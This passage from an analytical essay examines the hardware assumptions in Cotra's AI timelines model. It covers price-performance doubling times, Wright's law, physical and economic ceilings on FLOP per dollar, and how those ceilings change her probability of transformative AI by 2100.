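3. A technical adviser told her that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was so much better than its predecessor, the V100, that it fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

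The first reason favours a slower rate than the other two do.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett wrote that he thought the second reason was weak and the third even weaker. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power and so could run faster without overheating. Progress in supercomputers had slowed too. After a decade of slower progress, Barnett found it hard to imagine that engineers would suddenly start improving chips much faster. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years for the next fifty years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits.

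Barnett was right to doubt the third reason. The recent sales data shows that one new generation can make progress look very fast just after a period when it looked almost flat. The second reason is stronger than he allowed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the price-performance of ordinary processors has improved tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or doubled every 2.3 years, through several different technologies. That record is a reason not to project one slow decade's rate over the next fifty years, though it doesn't guarantee that another technology will arrive in time.

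Barnett cited Median Group's 2018 estimate as a doubling time of 3.5 years, but Epoch AI lists it as 1.5 years. Epoch AI also mentions that Median Group later corrected errors in its work, which might account for the discrepancy. Over ten years, a 3.5-year doubling time gives a 7-fold improvement and a 1.5-year one gives a 100-fold improvement, so it's worth checking which version of an estimate a forecast relies on.

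One reply to Barnett was that the price of computing in general is the wrong thing to measure. A commenter suggested that specialised chips, better networking and shorter numbers could make AI training cheaper much faster than other kinds of computing, at least for the next ten years or so. The estimates since then mostly fit that suggestion:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Doubling time |
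|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware | To early 2017 | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | All GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | Best-value GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI | Machine-learning chips, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI clusters, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 2.3 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI clusters, fastest format | 2019–2025 | 1.7 years |
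| Epoch AI | All AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a slower recent estimate. Growth of 30% a year means doubling every 2.6 years, which is close to Cotra's assumption.

All the estimates for AI hardware since 2010 give a shorter doubling time than Barnett's three to four years. For a forecast covering the next five years or so, a doubling time of about 2 years seems reasonable, with 1.7 and 2.6 years as alternatives to try. Barnett's argument, however, was about the next fifty years. The commenter who defended faster progress in AI chips also doubted that specialisation could speed up the trend permanently, so a few years of faster progress don't establish the long-run rate.

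### The price of AI output

Some forecasters use the prices AI companies charge for their models' output. These prices fall far faster than hardware prices, and estimates of their rate of decline vary even more. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the performance level and the test. These rates correspond to halving times of 3.8 months and 1.2 months.

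The median fall in cost in Epoch AI's analysis was about 50-fold a year, or about 200-fold using only data since January 2024. These rates correspond to halving times of 2.1 and 1.6 months. This small difference in halving time changes a five-year forecast by a factor of about 1,000. A couple of years of data is too little to justify projecting either rate that far.

Gundlach and colleagues, in *Price of Progress* (2025), found a much slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms. To do this, they looked only at open models, where competition limits how much profit margins distort prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes their estimate of this contribution as about threefold a year.

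Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives about 4.5-fold, close to the bottom of their range. A 50-fold fall would need another factor of 11 from other causes. Companies may have cut profit margins, or trained small models to do well on the tests used. Either could make prices fall quickly for a while without making computation cheaper.

The price of a fixed level of performance is also a poor guide to the price of the best performance available. Running the newest frontier models has become 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the models are bigger and do more reasoning before they answer. An analyst can therefore find that prices are falling rapidly or rising rapidly, depending on whether they hold performance constant.

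The price of AI output falls partly because algorithms improve, so a forecaster who uses that decline as the hardware trend and then adds a separate trend for algorithms counts algorithmic progress twice.

### Tying cost to production

So far, every trend has been a function of time, as if computing got cheaper because the calendar advanced. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. According to Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

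cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here a is a constant and w measures how much manufacturers learn from experience. If w is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80.

When production grows exponentially at g OOM a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall exponentially at w × g OOM a year. A forecaster with only the cost data couldn't tell whether time or production caused the decline. Wright's law and a rule based on time alone give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

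Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik tested both rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted several rules to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each one predicted the later part. Wright's law predicted costs most accurately, closely followed by the generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs decline steadily over time. Production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the two rules usually made similar predictions.

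AI chips may provide such a chance, because their production has grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by 0.40 OOM a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has grown by 0.17 OOM a year since 2023. If cumulative production has grown at about the same rate as sales, w is 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price of computation by about 26%.

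The estimate is very rough because it comes from two or three years of data, and because AI chips also benefit from experience manufacturers gain by making phones and other computers. But it shows how much the choice of rule could matter. If production growth fell to 0.20 OOM a year and stayed there, under Wright's law the doubling time of price-performance would eventually lengthen from 1.7 years to about 3.5, while a forecast based on time alone would leave it at 1.7.

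The amount of computing power sold is the money spent multiplied by performance per dollar, so slower growth in spending means slower growth in production. Under Wright's law, prices would then fall more slowly, which would slow production growth further. If spending on AI chips grew only as fast as an economy growing 3% a year, the same value of w would eventually give a doubling time of more than 30 years for performance per dollar. In Cotra's model, by contrast, hardware keeps improving on a schedule that doesn't depend on spending, even after spending reaches its limit.

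A commenter on Barnett's post reached a similar conclusion from the cost of chip factories, which he estimated doubles about every four years. The world economy takes about 25 years to double. The manufacturer TSMC opened a $17 billion factory in 2020, and at these rates a single factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year by about 2080. That can't happen, so the growth in factory costs has to slow first. The commenter argued that if progress depends on ever more expensive factories, a doubling time of 3.5 years could lengthen to about 20 years.

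Another commenter objected that expensive factories also make more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. Manufacturers might choose smaller, less productive factories if money ran short. The first commenter, who worked in the industry, replied that smaller factories are much less efficient and that some machines can't be scaled down at all. The size of the efficiency loss is uncertain, and much of the relevant data is proprietary.

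## Setting a ceiling on further hardware improvement

A ceiling would end the fall in the price of computation, which costlier factories would only slow. A long forecast needs a ceiling because a constant halving time eventually implies enormous amounts of computation per dollar. Without a ceiling, computing would get a billion times cheaper between 2025 and 2100 at Cotra's rate. With her limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, the price would stop falling in about 2078.

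According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra's allowance of roughly 6 orders of magnitude is half of what computing gained in the 60 years before her report. Past progress can't show where future progress will stop, so forecasters have looked to physics, engineering and economics for a better basis for estimating the limit.

### When the ceiling matters

Dividing the ceiling in OOM by 0.301 gives the number of doublings it allows, and multiplying by the halving time gives the years until it takes effect. Counting from 2025:

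| Ceiling | Halving time of 2 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM (100-fold) | 2038 | 2042 | 2048 |
| 3 OOM (1,000-fold) | 2045 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 6.4 OOM (Cotra) | 2068 | 2078 | 2099 |

If progress stops abruptly at the ceiling, a forecast depends only on the halving time until the date in the table, and only on the ceiling after that. Suppose two forecasters accept a ceiling of 2 OOM but assume halving times of 2 and 3.5 years. Their estimates of FLOP per dollar differ by a factor of 4.4 in 2035 but are identical from 2048 on. With Cotra's ceiling, they would disagree until 2099, and the gap would peak at 2.7 OOM in 2068.

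A forecast that ends in 2035 doesn't need a ceiling unless the forecaster expects progress to stop within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. In a forecast that runs to 2100, the ceiling can matter more than the halving time. Cotra considered her hardware forecast particularly unreliable after 2040, as Hadshar notes, and only one date in the table is earlier than that.

The dates also depend on the starting value. Cotra's 2022 revision raised her starting value almost tenfold. If the limit stays at 10²⁴, the remaining room for improvement shrinks from 6.4 to 5.4 OOM, and hardware with a 2.5-year halving time reaches the limit by 2070 instead of 2078.

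Progress could also slow before it stops. Cotra's trends are logistic curves, but a forecaster could apply the slowdown either to FLOP per dollar itself or to the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) gained. The table below compares the gains since 2025 for a 2.5-year halving time and a 6.4 OOM ceiling. In the last column, the yearly gain in OOM is proportional to the OOM left before the ceiling.

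| Year | Abrupt stop | Logistic curve in FLOP per dollar | Yearly gain shrinks with remaining OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 3.0 OOM | 3.0 OOM | 2.4 OOM |
| 2078 | 6.4 OOM | 6.1 OOM | 4.0 OOM |
| 2100 | 6.4 OOM | 6.4 OOM | 4.8 OOM |

An ordinary logistic curve gives almost the same projection as an abrupt stop. Its projection is lower by at most a factor of two, and the gap exceeds 0.1 OOM only within about five years of 2078. The slowdown in the last column starts immediately and lowers the projection for 2100 by 1.6 OOM.

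Cotra's forecast appears to follow the ordinary logistic curve. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett describes it as prices halving about every 2.5 years for 50 years and then saturating. Someone who expects progress to get steadily harder from now on therefore needs to lengthen the halving time as well as lower the ceiling to express that view.

### Physical limits on conventional chips

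Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must release a minimum amount of heat. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, equals k × T × ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Landauer's limit alone doesn't rule out Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules of electricity, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP at that ceiling. That is enough energy to erase about 12,500 bits at Landauer's limit.

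Real chips need much more energy than the minimum. They have to store bits reliably, switch many transistors for each calculation and charge the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could get once engineers had optimised all of this. (CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all of today's processors.) They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

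energy per operation = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range for a chip designed to use as little energy as possible, and assumed that each switched transistor charges one wire.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
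| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 | A minimal circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers, with varying overhead |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | From a tenth of today's value to today's value |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | About five times the projected spacing of transistors |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 | Studies of low-voltage circuits and an industry roadmap |

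Some of the low values are very optimistic. Wire capacitance barely changed between 2007 and 2022, yet its lowest value is based on a tenfold cut. The industry roadmap projects that transistor spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, while the shortest wire length is based on a spacing of 2.5 nanometres.

Ho and colleagues left out the current that leaks through transistors that aren't switching, because they considered it negligible with newer designs. With older transistors, leakage in a chip the size of Nvidia's H100 would use about 520 watts, most of the H100's 700-watt power limit. Newer designs could reduce that to about a hundredth of a watt.

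Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy, so the 16-bit estimate is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. They interpret this as a 50% chance that efficiency gains will end after a further 207-fold improvement.

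The standard deviation is about 0.7 OOM, so one standard deviation either side of the central estimate spans about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The most uncertain input is the number of transistors an operation has to switch. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Nobody knows how much of that difference engineers could remove without making the chip too specialised to be useful.

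The energy efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement takes 21 years, so efficiency gains would end in the mid-2040s.

### From energy to price

Energy efficiency limits FLOP per dollar because electricity costs money even if the chips are free. At the central estimate of the efficiency limit for conventional chips, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would power about 10²² FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, a hundredth of Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴. Reaching that ceiling with these chips would require electricity at about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

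Switching to 4-bit arithmetic would close much of the gap. The same dollar would then buy 1.7 × 10²³ operations, which is six times below Cotra's ceiling and within the uncertainty of the estimate. Researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks with 4-bit numbers, so a forecaster can't dismiss this possibility, but the compute requirement would then have to assume 4-bit arithmetic too. Both calculations also ignore cooling and assume the chips always run at full speed.

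For now, electricity is a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of powering it for five years at about $3,000. If its energy efficiency never improved, making the chip free would reduce the total cost only 11-fold. With the 207-fold efficiency gain as well, the cost could fall about 2,200-fold, or 3.3 OOM, from that of the H100 in 2023. It would reach that limit in about 2051 at a halving time of 2.5 years, or in about 2042 at the faster recent pace of 1.7 years.

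The same limit of 10²² FLOP per dollar is 4.4 OOM above Cotra's original value for 2025. The distances differ because an H100 running at full speed already delivers about 12 times Cotra's original figure. It is safer to state a ceiling in FLOP per dollar and recalculate the distance when the starting value changes.

A ceiling of 10²² is better supported than 10²⁴ for a forecast based on conventional chips and 16-bit arithmetic. A forecaster who keeps the higher figure is assuming arithmetic with fewer bits, much cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer.

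### The 144-fold gain

In an appendix to her report, Cotra estimates that hardware could improve 144-fold in about 20 years. The figure is the product of the five rough guesses described earlier. Some critics of her model have treated it as the limit of conventional progress and any further improvement as speculative, but nothing in her list of guesses implies that hardware would stop improving after those 20 years.

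Much of Cotra's ceiling depends on things she couldn't itemise. A 144-fold gain is 2.2 OOM. Counting from 2025, FLOP per dollar would need another 4.2 OOM, or about 17,000-fold, from other sources to reach 10²⁴.

The list also separates better chips from cheaper ones. Transistors and chip design together contribute a factor of 18. The three cost savings contribute a factor of 8, and they partly depend on slower technical progress. When a design stays competitive for longer, its maker can spread research costs over more chips, and its buyer can spread the purchase price over more years. Manufacturers also have more time to optimise production.

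*Transformative AI and Compute* therefore expects chip performance to improve first and prices to fall later. FLOP per dollar could still rise even if chips stopped getting faster. The cost savings amount to three doublings in total, which would take seven and a half years at Cotra's rate, and a ceiling based only on chip performance would leave them out.

More specialised chips could bring a larger gain than the factor Cotra allowed for chip design. Bitcoin miners use chips that perform only the calculation Bitcoin requires and are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose processors. AI developers keep changing their methods, so a chip built for one fixed calculation could quickly become useless. If the field settled on a few basic operations, specialisation could bring another large gain, though probably only once.

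### What new technologies would have to add

Hadshar lists the technologies Cotra had in mind for the longer term: optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing. Cotra also expected some improvements nobody had thought of yet. Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't cover most of these. It excludes reversible and analog computing, optical connections, carbon nanotube wires and designs that calculate inside the memory.

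**Optical computing** uses light to do arithmetic. Data usually starts in electronic form, so the machine has to convert it to light and back, which takes time and energy. *The physics of optical computing* (2023) argues that designers have to engineer the whole system carefully, or such overheads can outweigh the benefits of using light.

A recent chip from the company Lightelligence has more than 16,000 optical components, according to Physics World. It multiplies a list of 64 binary values by a 64 × 64 grid of weights, which takes about 8,000 additions and multiplications, in one pass. An H100 does about 540,000 16-bit operations in each clock cycle. Optical hardware is still small by this measure, but the measure leaves out speed, and an optical chip might complete a pass faster than an H100 completes a cycle.

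**Three-dimensional circuits** stack layers of transistors. A commenter on Barnett's post who works in the chip industry thought manufacturing cost was a more pressing problem than overheating, which people often raise as the main one. Each extra layer needs more passes through the factory's machines, so a chip with twice as many layers takes roughly twice as much work. Each pass also carries a small risk of ruining the chip. If that risk is 1%, 90% of chips survive 10 passes but only 37% survive 100.

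Stacked flash memory has the same problem, even though its structure is far more regular than a processor's. Stacking may still make chips faster by shortening their wires, but it won't make each transistor much cheaper unless manufacturers find a way to make many layers at once.

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Related adiabatic circuits recover much of the energy stored in transistors and wires instead of losing it as heat. Ho and colleagues say this is very hard and would require a substantial redesign of today's chips.

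Reversible computing would also save little money at first. Electricity makes up about 9% of the five-year cost of an H100, so a chip that cost the same but used no electricity would cut the total by only about that share. The savings would be much larger once hardware was cheap enough for electricity to make up most of the cost. Reversible circuits save energy by switching more slowly, so a buyer might need more of them to do the same work.

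Quantum computers offer large speed-ups on particular kinds of problem, but those speed-ups don't necessarily lower the cost of ordinary multiplications, which is what a forecast in FLOP per dollar measures.

None of the evidence here supports a specific estimate near 17,000-fold, although some of these technologies could be combined, and computing has gone through several changes of technology that few people would have predicted. A forecaster could run the model with ceilings of 10²² and 10²⁴ and decide how much weight to give each, rather than building the whole gain into one ceiling.

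### The cost of chip factories

Economic limits could slow hardware progress before physical limits stop it. A commenter on Barnett's post extrapolated the rising cost of chip factories, a trend sometimes called Rock's law, and calculated that a single factory would cost a full year of world output by about 2080.

The commenter's arithmetic is right. World output in 2020 was about 5,000 times the cost of TSMC's new factory, so the factory cost has to double 12.3 times relative to the economy to equal world output. At the commenter's growth rates, that takes 59 years.

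The doubling time of factory costs is less certain. The same commenter cited a McKinsey report in which these costs grew 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, which implies a doubling time of 5.7 years. Using that figure moves the date to about 2110 and shortens the commenter's estimate of the eventual doubling time of FLOP per dollar from about 20 years to about 15.

A threshold lower than total world output is more informative, because nobody would spend all of that output on a factory. One factory would cost 1% of world output in about 2047 if costs double every four years, or 2061 if they grow by 13% a year. If the cost of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumes, FLOP per dollar would improve by 2.6 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2047, well short of her ceiling.

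The main objection was that newer factories also produce more, so one expensive factory can replace several cheaper ones. This is true until the industry needs less than one factory. In the commenter's example, the world goes from having two factories to having a budget for 0.02 of a factory that is 100 times as productive. Someone could build a factory for one-fiftieth of the ideal one's cost, but it would produce much less than one-fiftieth as much.

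Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, show why. The commenter cited the 2021 annual report of ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, which sold 42 extreme-ultraviolet machines that year at about €150 million each, compared with about €61 million for its older type. If each new generation cost 2.5 times as much as the last, the budget that bought 42 machines would buy only one after four generations.

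The machines are also hard to shrink because they produce ultraviolet light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser powerful enough to turn them into plasma. If the laser is too weak to do this, the machine produces no ultraviolet light.

Rising factory costs are a good reason to expect progress to slow eventually, but they don't set a ceiling on FLOP per dollar, because manufacturers could keep using existing factories and gradually improve them. The person who raised the objection expected transistor density to keep growing, though more slowly than under Moore's law. He accepted that this growth would suffer if improvements depend on what manufacturers learn by spending ever more.

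### If spending on chips stops growing

Chip companies pay for research largely out of sales, so if spending on chips levelled off, research budgets would probably level off too. If each improvement also takes more research than the last, a constant budget would buy smaller and smaller gains, and progress could nearly stop well before hardware reached its physical limits.

Sales of phones and other electronics also pay for better manufacturing, which would reduce the effect. New manufacturing methods take years to reach the market, so improvements funded during a boom could keep arriving after it ended.

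Competition might also force chip makers to cut their profit margins. Ho and colleagues say the cost of powering AI chips is becoming comparable to the cost of making them, before the seller's markup. If an H100 costs about $3,000 to make, selling it at that price would cut its five-year cost from $33,000 to $6,000, a 5.5-fold improvement in FLOP per dollar. At Cotra's rate, that equals about six years of progress. But this gain could happen only once, and the markup also pays for designing the next chip.

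## Converting extra computing power into probability

Lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP per dollar removes 2 OOM of hardware progress. The effect on a forecast depends on how much probability each OOM adds. In Cotra's model, each extra OOM of affordable computation adds only about six or seven percentage points to the probability for 2100, because her requirement distribution is very wide. With a narrow distribution, one OOM can add thirty points or more.

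### Reading a probability from the requirement distribution

The forecaster shifts the requirement distribution down to account for algorithmic progress, then adds up the probability at or below the computation a developer can afford that year. Suppose the shifted distribution puts 10% of its probability below 10³⁰ FLOP, 6% between 10³⁰ and 10³¹, and 7% between 10³¹ and 10³². A developer who can afford 10³¹ FLOP has a 16% chance of having enough, and one who can afford 10³² has a 23% chance. The tenfold increase in computation adds 7 percentage points, which is the probability the distribution puts in that range.

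In Cotra's model, the forecaster has to shift each anchor's distribution separately. The total is then

probability = w₁ × F₁(C) + w₂ × F₂(C) + …

where C is the affordable computation, w is an anchor's weight, and F is the share of that anchor's distribution at or below C. Cotra's weights for the six anchors add up to only 90%, so no amount of computation can raise the probability above that.

Some forecasts compare affordable computation with only the median of the distribution. Epoch AI extrapolated past growth, leaving out algorithmic progress, and found that training compute would pass the median of Cotra's anchors around August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. That interval covers uncertainty about how fast compute will grow but not about how much transformative AI will require, so it is much narrower than a 95% interval for its arrival would be.

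The distribution also has to change if developers use more and more computation without producing transformative AI. Cotra made one such adjustment by judgement. The brain's computation over a childhood comes to about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, that figure would have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's could be transformative. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was clearly not transformative. This was one of Cotra's reasons for using a median of 10²⁸ instead.

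A more formal way is to remove the probability below the largest run so far and scale up the rest. If 8% of the distribution lies below that run, the probability of each remaining OOM rises by about a twelfth, so 6 percentage points become 6.5. This assumes that the run failed to be transformative because it was too small. If it failed for lack of suitable data, for example, the failure is weaker evidence about the compute requirement.

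### Probability per OOM in Cotra's model

The blogger nostalgebraist varied the total hardware improvement in Cotra's model and reported the resulting probabilities for 2100. The improvements tested are multiples of the 144-fold improvement that Cotra itemised.

| Total hardware gain | Gain in OOM | Probability by 2100 | Points per OOM since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% | |
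| 144 × 6 | 2.9 | 52% | 6.1 |
| 144 × 600 | 4.9 | 66% | 7.0 |
| 144 × 60,000 | 6.9 | 78% | 6.0 |

The last row is Cotra's own forecast. Its gain of 8.6 million-fold is larger than the 2.5 million-fold gain between her value for 2025 and her ceiling. The most likely explanation is that nostalgebraist counted from 2020. On Cotra's assumptions, a dollar bought about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year, and her ceiling is 8.3 million times that. Counting from 2025 would spread the same 44 points over 6.4 OOM, or 6.9 points per OOM, so the starting year makes little difference to the conversion.

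Counted from 2020, the third row corresponds to a ceiling of about 10²² FLOP per dollar, the limit calculated earlier for conventional chips using 16-bit arithmetic. Replacing Cotra's ceiling with this one would therefore lower her probability for 2100 from 78% to about 66%.

The points per OOM are so steady because Cotra spread the probability within each neural-network anchor evenly over effective horizons on a logarithmic scale. Her three neural-network anchors cover horizons from one second to 32 years, which is nine OOM, and the compute requirement rises in proportion to the horizon. Epoch AI gives the weights as 15% for short horizons, 30% for medium and 20% for long. Each anchor spans three OOM, so the weights work out at 5, 10 and 6.7 points per OOM, or about 7 on average. Uncertainty about other quantities, such as how much computation the brain does, smooths out the steps between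 these rates.

Across the whole distribution, the average probability per order of magnitude of compute is lower, because the lifetime and evolution anchors widen the distribution in both directions. Spreading 90% of the probability over 20 orders of magnitude gives 4.5 percentage points for each.

Multiplying the probability gained per OOM by the number of OOMs added each year gives the probability gained per year. Cotra's trends start at 0.42 OOM a year, so at 5 points per OOM the probability rises by about 2 points a year. At the recent pace of 1.18 OOM a year, it would rise by about 6. Cotra's forecast goes from 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050, an average of 1.9 points a year, and then takes another fifty years to reach 78%. Most of that slowdown occurs because affordable computation grows more slowly after spending reaches its limit.

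### Luu's misreading

The programmer Dan Luu cited nostalgebraist's figures in a review of futurists' predictions, but took the 34% as the probability for a 144-fold gain. On that reading, a further sixfold hardware improvement raised the probability by 18 percentage points, while the next factor of 10,000 raised it by only 26. Luu concluded that the model's behaviour made no sense.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong noticed the mistake. The 34% was for no improvement, so the 18 points came from an 864-fold gain. The commenter said he was married to Cotra, so he was almost certainly Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* names as her fiancé.

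Christiano's correction is right, and the table shows how much difference it makes. A 144-fold gain is 2.2 OOM, which at 6.1 points per OOM gives a probability of about 47%. Multiplying the gain by six adds 0.78 OOM and raises the probability to 52%, an increase of about 5 points rather than the 18 Luu thought it would add.

A reader called ESRogs passed on the correction, and Luu amended the post, calling the mistake "a fairly major error" but saying it didn't affect his conclusion. Writing the gains in orders of magnitude from a stated year would have made the mistake much less likely, since few people would expect a step of 0.78 orders of magnitude to matter almost as much as a step of 4.

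### How much the forecast depends on Moore's law

The amended objection is that the result still depends too heavily on one poorly supported number. Luu points out that the probability ranges from 34% with no further hardware progress to 88% with unlimited FLOP per dollar. Cotra expected about 6 orders of magnitude of improvement and considered 4 conservative, but Luu saw no good reason to believe either figure.

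According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, nostalgebraist had similarly argued that the whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law continues, using the term loosely for the falling price of computation. If it does continue, developers will eventually have enough computation for almost anything, including rerunning evolution.

We can check this with Cotra's inputs. Her limit on spending reaches about $2.2 trillion by 2100, which buys about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 2020 hardware, or 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP if hardware reaches her ceiling on FLOP per dollar. By then, the compute requirement for each anchor has also fallen as far as she allows.

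| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2100 (FLOP) | Affordable on 2020 hardware? | Affordable at Cotra's ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10²⁹ | Yes | Yes |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³⁰ | No | Yes |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³¹ | No | Yes |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁴ | No | Yes |
| Evolution | 10% | 10³⁶ | No | Yes |

Nostalgebraist was right about the last column. Cotra's ceiling is just high enough to make the median of every anchor affordable, including the evolution anchor. That is why her probability for 2100 is 78%, out of a maximum of 90%.

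The evolution anchor shows the weakness most clearly. Luu quotes Karnofsky, who calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because evolution is such an inefficient way to search, and who notes that even this analysis gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Luu replied that the estimate relies on hardware improving past an unsupported threshold. The table supports his objection and shows how an analysis can be conservative about the computation required but optimistic about hardware. At Cotra's ceiling, affordable computation is only about twice the median for evolution. With a ceiling of 10²² FLOP per dollar, it would be about 1/45 of that median, and the chance would be well below 50%.

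The 34% also surprised both critics. Luu thought it too high for a world in which computers never improve. Nostalgebraist described it as the result of algorithmic progress alone, but spending also contributes a lot. If the budget stayed at $1 billion, 2020 hardware would provide only about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2100, enough to reach the median for only the lifetime anchor. Raising the budget to $2.2 trillion adds 3.3 OOM, and algorithms add 2 to 5, depending on the anchor.

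So the 34% assumes that someone will eventually spend $2.2 trillion on a single training run using chips no better than those of 2020. A forecaster who finds that absurd has a reason to lower the spending limit, but not to reject the method of converting computation into probability, which correctly reflects the assumed limit.

Christiano thought it was an exaggeration to call hardware the most important variable. It takes 7 orders of magnitude of extra compute to change the probability by 44 points, and he considered the uncertainty about AI training much greater. The anchors' medians with 2020 algorithms run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 13 orders of magnitude.

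He also argued that the real uncertainty is smaller than the full 7 OOM, because physics limits the top of the range and ordinary technological extrapolation limits the bottom. Cotra's revised figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, already raises the bottom 1.5 OOM above her 2020 starting point. If hardware never improved again, the probability for 2100 would be about 43% instead of 34%. The physical limits at the top are less favorable to Cotra's forecast, since the best-supported limit for conventional chips gives a probability of 66%.

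Christiano's last point, that forecasts for the next 10 or 20 years barely change, is true if hardware improves up to the ceiling but not if it stops improving altogether. With prices halving every 2.5 years from Cotra's original 2025 value, hardware wouldn't reach an 864-fold gain over 2020 until 2045. The last three rows of nostalgebraist's table therefore give almost the same forecast until then, though they differ by up to 26 percentage points in 2100. If hardware had stopped improving in 2020, developers in 2045 would have 2.9 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra projected, which would lower the probability by around 18 percentage points.

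A forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling should average the probabilities that the possible ceilings give. Equal weight on ceilings of 10²² and 10²⁴ gives 72% for 2100, and equal weight on all four rows of nostalgebraist's table gives 57.5%. Cotra entered a single value near the top of the range, so her 78% doesn't allow for the chance that hardware falls short of it. Luu's complaint that the model's result doesn't reflect this uncertainty is fair.

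Each OOM adds about the same probability here, so the forecaster can average the gains first and then convert the result to a probability. The four gains in the table average 3.7 OOM, and a single ceiling at 3.7 OOM would give about 57%, almost exactly the average of the four probabilities. This shortcut fails with a narrow distribution, where the forecaster has to calculate the probability for each ceiling before averaging.

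### Changing the halving time

The same conversion works for the rate of improvement. If the price of computation halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, a dollar buys 0.86 OOM less computation in 2050. Each OOM is worth about 6.3 percentage points on average in nostalgebraist's table, so the slower rate lowers Cotra's probability for 2050 from 46% to about 41%. Her probability rises by about 2 points a year in this period, so this delays the forecast by two or three years.

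| Year | Computation lost with a 3.5-year halving time | Approximate fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.34 OOM | 2 points |
| 2050 | 0.86 OOM | 5 points |
| 2078 | 1.8 OOM | 11 points |
| 2100 | None | None |

The loss peaks in 2078, when hardware on the faster path reaches Cotra's ceiling, and is gone by 2099. The halving time matters about twice as much in 2078 as in 2050, but looking only at the probability for 2100 would miss its effect.

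Even the fastest and slowest halving times compared earlier, 2 and 4.1 years, lead to a gap of just under 2 OOM after 25 years, which changes the probability by only about 12 percentage points.

### Narrow requirement distributions

These effects are small because Cotra was so unsure of the requirement. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives the requirement a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, and that affordable computation in 2050 will exactly match the median requirement if prices halve every 2.5 years. The table shows the effect of a 3.5-year halving time, which leaves developers with 0.86 OOM less computation.

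| Standard deviation of the requirement | Probability by 2050, halving in 2.5 years | Halving in 3.5 years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOM | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| 2 OOM | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
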